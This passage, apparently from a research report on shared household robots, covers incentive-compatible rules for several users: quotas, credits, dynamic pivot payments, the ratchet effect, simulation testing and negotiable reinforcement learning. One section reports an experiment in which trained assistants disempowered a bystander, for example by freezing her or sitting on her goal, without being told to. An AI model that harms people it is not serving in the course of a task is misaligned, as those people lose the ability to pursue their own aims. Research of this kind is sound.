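Without a limit, both people call every request urgent, and a coin toss decides who gets the robot each evening. Each can expect a total value of (3 × 5 + 7 × 1)/2 = 11. With a limit of three urgent requests each, calling a request urgent raises Ana's chance of getting the robot from 35% to 85%. If both are honest, each can expect 3 × 5 × 0.85 + 7 × 1 × 0.35 = 15.2. If Ana calls a routine request urgent, she has to leave an urgent one unmarked and loses 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2 on average. A quota discourages feigned need, even if the robot can't recognise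 it, because each false alarm leaves her with one fewer urgent label for a real need.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's method does not require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, and groups cannot gain by colluding. These are clear advantages over VCG. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later found an error in the 2007 paper's definition of approximate truthfulness. They report in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* that, with a looser bound, the share of lies still disappears as the number of decisions grows.

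Quotas work well only over many decisions. If each request has an independent 30% chance of being urgent, someone who makes ten requests will have exactly three urgent ones only 27% of the time. If she has fewer, she can use the spare labels on routine requests, and if she has more, she has to leave some emergencies unmarked. Over 1,000 requests, the urgent share will usually be within one or two percentage points of 30%.

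Large numbers do not help if a person's needs change. Suppose Ana falls ill and eight of her ten requests are urgent. She can mark only three as urgent, and on average the robot will turn down more than three of the other five urgent ones. In more than half of those cases, it will be doing something routine for Ben instead. The robot could raise her quota if she asked, but then everyone would have a reason to ask. It could set each person's quota by how often they had needed help, but then people would gain by exaggerating their needs while it was counting.

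### Credits that change hands

An artificial currency makes the quota more flexible. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) proposes one called karma for situations such as two cars meeting at an intersection. Those who give way earn karma, which helps them go first another time. In the flat, Ana and Ben could start with three credits each. Whoever got the robot by calling a request urgent would give one credit to the other.

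Paying each other in credits would help Ana through a short illness. If Ben paid her for the robot's help with his three urgent requests, she could pay for help with six of hers instead of three. But if she stayed ill, most of the credits would end up with Ben, and over the long run she could pay for urgent help only about as often as he did. Credits therefore can't make up for a lasting difference in need between two people.

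The group can correct this by giving more credits to people with greater needs, provided it measures need in a way that is hard to fake. Feeding America, a network of American food banks, has done something similar since 2005. Canice Prendergast explains in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) that food banks bid for truckloads of food with an artificial currency, and that those serving more poor people receive more of it. Such a currency can therefore work in practice, but the network's users are organisations with staff who bid regularly. Ana might not want to budget credits before asking for help with the shopping.

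If people have too many credits, they lose almost nothing by raising a false alarm, and if they have too few, they may save them for emergencies that never come. Credits lose their value to someone who is about to move out, so that person has a reason to call everything urgent in the last few weeks.

### Paying for delay

When people can pay real money, the robot can charge them as their needs change. Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki extended VCG to this case in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (2010). In each period, each person pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others, including the effect on what the robot can do later.

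Suppose the robot does one job a day, and each day's delay reduces a job's value by 10%. Ana's job is worth 6, Ben's 4 and Cara's 3, so the robot does them in that order. Ana delays the other two by a day each, so Ben loses 0.40 and Cara loses 0.27, and Ana pays the total of 0.67. Ben delays only Cara and pays 0.30 on the second day. Cara delays no one and pays nothing. If the robot could do only one of the jobs, Ana would pay 4, the value of the job that Ben would lose. A robot that will eventually do everyone's job can therefore discourage exaggeration with quite small payments.

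Honesty is each person's best choice in every period under this rule, as long as the others are honest too. The robot must know how people's needs tend to change. The problems with collusion, unequal wealth and money leaving the group remain.

Nobody appears to have tried any of these rules with people who share a physical robot. Physical robots have long taken part in auctions. In *Sold!* (2002), for instance, Brian Gerkey and Maja Matarić had robots bid against each other for tasks. The robots were programmed to bid according to how well each could do the task, so the auction did not need to deter false bids.

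## When the people and the robot keep learning from each other

Most of the rules described so far work in one pass, in which people demonstrate or report and the robot then acts. A household robot would keep watching its owners for years, and they would notice how it reacts and adjust to it. Researchers model this as a Markov game, in which several agents, each with their own reward, choose actions that jointly change the situation at every step.

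### The game over many steps

With N people and one robot, the game has these parts:

- a state, such as the temperature of the flat, the dishes in the sink and the time of day;
- an action for each person and for the robot at every step, which together determine how likely each next state is;
- a private reward function Rᵢ for each person, which neither the robot nor the other people know;
- an observation for each player, meaning the part of the state and of the others' actions that this player can see;
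- a discount factor;
- a welfare function W, which the robot applies to everybody's total reward over time.

The one-pass version that Fickinger and colleagues analyse is a special case.

W applies to totals, which matters when a robot can help only one of two people each evening and wants to do as well as possible by whoever is worst off. One person gets nothing each evening, so the robot would always fail if evenings were judged separately, but over a month it can succeed by taking turns.

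The robot also has to keep a belief about N reward functions at once, and it cannot infer them from actions alone. As the block-building example of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac showed, what an action reveals depends on what the human would have done if she had wanted something else. If Ana asks for 14 degrees, she may like 14, or she may like 18 and be exaggerating by four degrees. With several people, how much she exaggerates also depends on what she expects of Ben and of the robot. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* considers other agents that influence the person a system is learning from. It shows that in the limiting case, where such an agent can manipulate the person's behaviour arbitrarily, watching that person reveals nothing about their reward function.

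### Why guarantees for one round weaken

A rule can be strategyproof in a single round but not when the same people face it repeatedly. In an invented example, a robot cooks one dinner an evening for Ana and Ben. It picks one of them at random and cooks whatever that person names. Ana's favourite is curry and Ben's is soup. Each values their own favourite at 1, pasta at 0.9 and the other's favourite at 0. On a single evening, naming your favourite is a dominant strategy.

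Now suppose Ana and Ben can each see what the other names. Ben names pasta as long as Ana does, but if she ever names curry, he names soup from then on. Ana gets 0.9 an evening if she always names pasta. If she names curry, she gets 0.95 on average tonight but 0.5 on every later evening, so her best response is to keep claiming that pasta is her favourite. The false reports make both of them better off when they eat together, but the robot learns the wrong favourites.

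Learning adds a second difficulty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says training is unstable when a rule-maker and the people under the rule both adapt, because each side's problem changes whenever the other side changes its policy. The two flatmates can illustrate this. Ana likes 18 degrees, Ben likes 22, and the robot sets the average of their reports. Each at first expects the other to be honest, so Ana asks for 14 and Ben for 26. Suppose the robot works out from the jumpers they wear that both have tripled their distance from 20 degrees, and starts dividing that distance by three. If each expects the other to repeat last week's report, Ana now asks for 2 degrees and Ben for 38. Once the robot corrects for that too, they ask for −34 and 74.

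The flat stays at 20 degrees throughout, but the flatmates' reports keep getting more extreme. If the dial has limits, one flatmate soon reports the lowest setting and the other the highest, and the robot can no longer tell whether Ana likes 18 degrees or 16.

Even if everyone does settle into a routine, it may not be the best one. Suppose a robot gets better at helping each person with whatever they do most. Ana would rather clean and Ben would rather cook, but in the first week Ana happened to cook and Ben to clean, so the robot learned to chop for Ana and scrub with Ben. If only one of them switched, the flat would have two cooks or two cleaners, and the robot would have the wrong training for whoever switched, so neither does. Both would have been better off with the jobs swapped, and that arrangement would have been just as stable.

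Game theory covers equilibria much more fully than how people reach them, as Andrew Critch, a co-author of the papers that introduced the multi-principal game, pointed out in an AXRP interview with Filan (2020). He added that in many games, finding an equilibrium takes more computation than the players are likely to have. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) addresses the designer's side of the problem, proposing a framework for AI systems that must get information and effort from agents whose goals and ways of learning are unknown to the system.

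### A fixed rule or a robot that keeps updating

A robot that commits to a fixed rule simplifies the problem, because people can learn their best response to the rule and a designer can predict that response. A robot that keeps updating can correct its mistakes, but people will take into account that their actions now may change how it treats them later.

Economists call one result of this the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a central planner who sets production targets for a firm and revises them based on the firm's results. A firm that does well gets a harder target next time, so firms produce less than they could. With a shared robot, a person who does well gets less help next time.

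An invented example shows how updating changes the temptation to feign need. Dana works in a shared workshop and can assemble ten chairs a week. The robot helps people who assembled seven or fewer in the week it looked at. Dana stays for ten weeks and cares only about how many chairs she ends up with. The robot either decides whom to help once, after the first week, or decides every week based on the week before.

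| Weekly help is worth | Robot decides once | Robot decides every week |
|---|---|---|
| Four chairs | Dana gains 33 and holds back 3 | Dana gains 9 and holds back 27 |
| Two chairs | Dana gains 15 and holds back 3 | Dana is honest |

A robot that keeps watching is harder to exploit, because Dana gives something up every week she pretends. If the help is worth less to her than what she gives up, she stops pretending. But if it is worth more, she holds back for nine weeks instead of one, and the workshop loses nine times as much of her work.

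The robot's memory makes this worse. Suppose Dana has a rush order in the third week and wants to work at full speed. One honest week leaves her one chair worse off if the robot looks only at the latest week, but seven chairs worse off if it remembers her best week and never helps her again. Judging people by their best performance therefore gives them a reason never to perform well.

Could the robot pay Dana to reveal her ability at the start? It would have to offer her more than the nine chairs she can gain by hiding it. A weaker colleague, who could manage ten chairs only by working through the night, might then do so once, take the bonus, and leave the workshop. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, analysed a principal who revises the terms after seeing an agent's first-period performance. They found that agents of different ability often behave alike,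 which economists call pooling, and that no first-period scheme gets every level of ability to show itself. (Their proof lets ability take any value in a range.)

A longer relationship does not solve the problem. In Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, a firm that can make only short-term contracts employs a worker who may or may not be productive. When both sides are very patient, the firm offers terms under which it never learns anything if the worker is probably unproductive, and dismisses the unproductive type at the start if the worker is probably productive. A robot can't dismiss the people it works for, and one that stopped serving whoever seemed weak would defeat its purpose, so the outcome in which it never learns is the more relevant warning.

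The ratchet disappears if the principal can commit to a scheme for the whole relationship. Laffont and Tirole (1988) report that if the agent's ability also stays the same, the best scheme is the best one-period scheme, repeated. The principal deliberately ignores what it learns about the agent along the way. They also describe earlier work by David Baron and David Besanko on a regulator who promises only to treat a firm fairly later. Even that limited promise can be enough for firms of different ability to behave differently from the start.

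A robot could also make a limited promise. Suppose everyone in the workshop starts with help worth four chairs a week, and Dana's help falls by only 0.3 of a chair after each week she works at full output. Holding back three chairs in the first week would gain her at most 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 chairs over the other nine weeks, and holding back later would gain her even less, so she works honestly. But over the ten weeks the robot gives her 26.5 chairs' worth of help she doesn't need.

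Any promise of this kind does the most harm when people's needs change. If Dana injures her hand in the fourth week, a robot that made its only decision after the first week will not help her for the rest of her stay. The designer can allow exceptions, such as for a doctor's note, but each exception gives people something new to claim falsely. The promise also depends on the manufacturer. If the company can install new software that uses old records, Dana has reason to keep her ability out of those records whatever the current rule is. The promise is more believable if the robot deletes last month's observations than if it stores them and is only programmed not to use them.

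### Testing a rule on simulated people

Because theory says little about how people and a robot will adapt to each other, designers can try a rule on simulated people first. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs improve their policies by trial and error in the same environment. A test of a rule could work as follows:

1. Build a simulated household or workplace, and give each simulated person a private reward function drawn at random.
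2. Define honest behaviour, for instance as what a person would do if the robot's later help did not depend on it. Let everyone follow it and record each person's total reward.
3. Fix the robot's rule, keep all but one person honest, and train that person to maximise her own reward.
4. Measure how much she gains over honesty, and how much the others lose.
5. Train all the simulated people together, several times from different starting points, to see whether they settle down and whether they always end up in the same place.
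6. Change the rule to remove the most profitable deviation, and go back to the third step.

In the workshop, the fourth step would give a gain of 9 for the robot that decides every week and 0 for the one that reduces its help slowly. In general, the result is a lower bound on how much somebody can gain by exploiting the rule, because the program may not find the best lie. A rule with a gain of 0 may therefore still be exploitable.

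The robot can also learn its rule, in an outer loop around the simulated people's own learning. *The AI Economist* (2020) did this for income tax. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses, trying to maximise their own long-run benefit after tax. A simulated government learned a tax schedule. It could see incomes and possessions but had to apply the same rates to everyone. Training both sides together was unstable, so the researchers first let the workers adapt to random taxes, then let the government start learning. They also rewarded the government for keeping its schedule varied, so that the workers would meet many tax rates.

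In a simple economy with only one period, for which economists can calculate the best tax, the program found the same answer. In the larger simulation, the 2020 study reports a balance between equality and productivity 16% better than under the alternatives, which included a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers also learned to avoid tax by earning more in some tax periods and less in others, although nobody had programmed them to. In a later paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) report that the learned taxes outperformed the alternatives despite such strategies. The tax avoidance is the most useful finding for a shared robot, because it shows that simulated people can game a rule in ways its designers did not think of.

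*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) also used real people. Players received different amounts of money and decided how much to put into a public fund, which then grew and went back to them under a redistribution rule. In the version described in *HCMD-zero* (2022), four people play ten rounds and the fund grows by a factor of 1.6. If the rule divides the fund equally, players get back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin they put in, so each does best by putting in nothing. Contributions under equal division did decline over time.

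The researchers trained simulated players to imitate recorded human play, then used these players to train a program to design a rule that most people would vote for. Real players tried both the program's rule and a conventional one, and a majority preferred the program's. In *HCMD-zero*, the vote could decide which rule the players faced in a third, paid stage. With only two rules to choose from, nobody had a reason to vote against their own preference.

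Neither project tested feigned need. The redistribution rule could consider how much money each player started with, which a person feigning need would hide. The simulated tax authority had access to real incomes, so workers could appear to earn less only by actually earning less.

### One assistant and two simulated people

More recent work has studied assistants rather than governments. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that serves one simulated person, the user, while a second, the bystander, moves around the same 5-by-5 grid. Each person tries to reach a target square, and boxes can block their way. Each time a person reaches their target, they get a reward and a new target.

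The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment by how much information her next three actions carry about the state that follows. If the same thing happens whatever she does, her empowerment is zero. They counted her as disempowered if she had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and act on it. For each set of abilities, the table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

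| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander although nobody had told them to. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards her goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on top of the goal for the rest of the run. The assistant that inferred goals froze her whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as noise. The other assistant planned for a bystander who moves at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

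The comparison with random behaviour makes some of the percentages hard to interpret. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left her there because the user never needed that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. Leaving her there therefore counts as disempowering her, even though she was no worse off than at the start.

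In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the first kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. With two principals, this trade-off becomes a question of how to choose W, and the researchers note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

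The two simulated people planned routes to their goals but did not learn how to influence the assistant. Yang and colleagues leave adaptive bystanders to future work. Such a bystander might learn to stay away from the user to avoid being frozen by the assistant. If the assistant served her too, she might learn to look more helpless than she was. The experiment therefore shows that helping one person can harm another even when neither acts strategically, but it does not show what happens when both try to influence the assistant.

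### Whether simulated learners resemble people

A reinforcement learner can try a lie thousands of times without consequences and has no aversion to lying. People get few attempts, usually think only a step or two ahead, and often dislike lying, as the experiments on human behaviour showed. In these respects, simulations probably overestimate how much people will exploit a rule.

In other respects, simulations make people look too harmless, because a simulated person can do only what the programmer has allowed for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the AI Economist's advantage depends on no one reacting in ways outside the modelled set of actions. Dana could ask a colleague to assemble chairs under her name, lend the robot to a friend, or complain to the manufacturer, and a simulation without these options would never show her doing so.

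The 2020 tax study is one of the few that tested its learned schedule with people. When participants recruited through Mechanical Turk played a simplified version of the game, the schedule achieved about the same balance between equality and productivity as Saez's formula. Its earlier 16% advantage over the alternatives did not carry over, though the schedule did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

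Simulated players that imitate recorded behaviour, as in Democratic AI, should be more lifelike than reward-driven learners, but the people recorded were reacting to the old rules. If nobody had a reason to feign need under those rules, the imitators won't do so under a new rule, even if real people would. Reward-driven learners are therefore better for finding weaknesses in a rule, while imitators are better for predicting how people will behave under rules similar to those already tried. Trials with real people are still needed in both cases.

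### Giving more weight to whoever predicts better

People who share a robot may disagree about facts as well as about what they want, and over many steps the robot can find out who was right about the facts. Critch (2017) introduced negotiable reinforcement learning to study this situation in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, before the multi-principal game existed. He wanted to make sharing a machine more attractive than building separate, competing ones, whether the owners are a couple with a household robot or two nations with a powerful AI system.

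Critch looked for Pareto-optimal policies, where no change can make one person better off without making another worse off. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if everyone has the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of the people's rewards, with fixed weights. Critch showed that this does not hold when beliefs differ.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) describe a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The robot will see the cake before dividing it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both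 prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour. A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's preferences can't carry it out, because it would treat red and green cakes alike.

The robot may choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected rewards it can achieve form a convex shape, one without dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights w₁ and w₂. Here U₁ is Alice's total reward and E₁ is the expectation according to her own beliefs, while U₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for Bob.

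We can then imagine a single world in which a hidden coin toss decides, with probabilities w₁ and w₂, whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs and rewards are the true ones. The expected reward in this world equals the sum of Alice's and Bob's expected rewards, weighted by w₁ and w₂, so the robot can plan as if it had one principal.

Finally, a robot in that world learns about the coin from what it sees. By Bayes' rule, the weight on person j after the observations o₁, …, oₜ is proportional to

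wⱼ · Pⱼ(o₁, …, oₜ | the robot's actions),

where Pⱼ is the probability that person j's beliefs gave to those observations. Each person's weight thus grows or shrinks with the accuracy of their predictions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. When people share the same beliefs, the weights never move, and Harsanyi's result returns.

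Desai and colleagues tried this on a grid with two goals, one for each principal. The first principal believed that the robot's moves always succeed, and the second believed that one in five fails. In a world where moves always succeed, the robot first headed for the second principal's goal. Each successful move multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight moves, that weight was about six times its starting value, and the robot turned towards the first principal's goal. In a world where moves can fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell permanently to zero.

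Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) disagreed about whether such a robot encourages people to misreport their beliefs. One thought that rewarding accurate models removes the problem of cheating, while another doubted that people would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely. The cake example shows that people can gain by misreporting. Suppose the robot asks Alice and Bob for their beliefs and applies the formula with equal starting weights, and each person chooses between telling the truth and claiming to be 50% sure of either colour. Each cell of this table, worked out for this report, gives the reward Alice expects according to her true beliefs, followed by the reward Bob expects according to his.

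| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| **Alice claims 50%** | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

If Bob is honest and Alice claims 50%, she still gets the whole cake when it looks red, because 0.5 is more than twice Bob's 0.1. When it looks green, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, which are close enough for the robot to split the cake, so she gets half instead of nothing. Alice expects more by claiming 50% whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. If both claim 50%, the bet disappears and each gets 20, as if the robot had always split the cake.

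The formula rewards accuracy with weight, but a person wants cake, not the largest possible weight. Once she has enough weight to win in the case she expects, she does better to use the rest as insurance against the other case. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Critch then worked, lists getting people to report their beliefs and goals honestly among six open problems. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of that problem since.

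People who stay near the robot can also cheat by making their predictions come true. If Alice predicts that the sink will be full every evening, she can leave her dishes in it and shift weight in the robot's decisions from Bob to herself. The theory doesn't cover this, since it assumes that the principals agree on a policy and then don't intervene. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, acknowledge that real principals usually keep living in the robot's environment and leave that case to future work.

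Even with honest reports, the result can be unfair. Critch told Filan that he does not recommend the formula for running a shared machine. People with wrong beliefs would sign up because the arrangement looks good to them, and would then lose influence with every observation. He would rather the parties shared information before they start. The person who loses influence may also leave the arrangement. When Desai and colleagues calculated what each principal would expect at every step, the second principal's expectations held up until the robot turned towards the other goal, then dropped sharply. They warn that such a person may be tempted to end the cooperation, which in a shared flat could mean switching the robot off.
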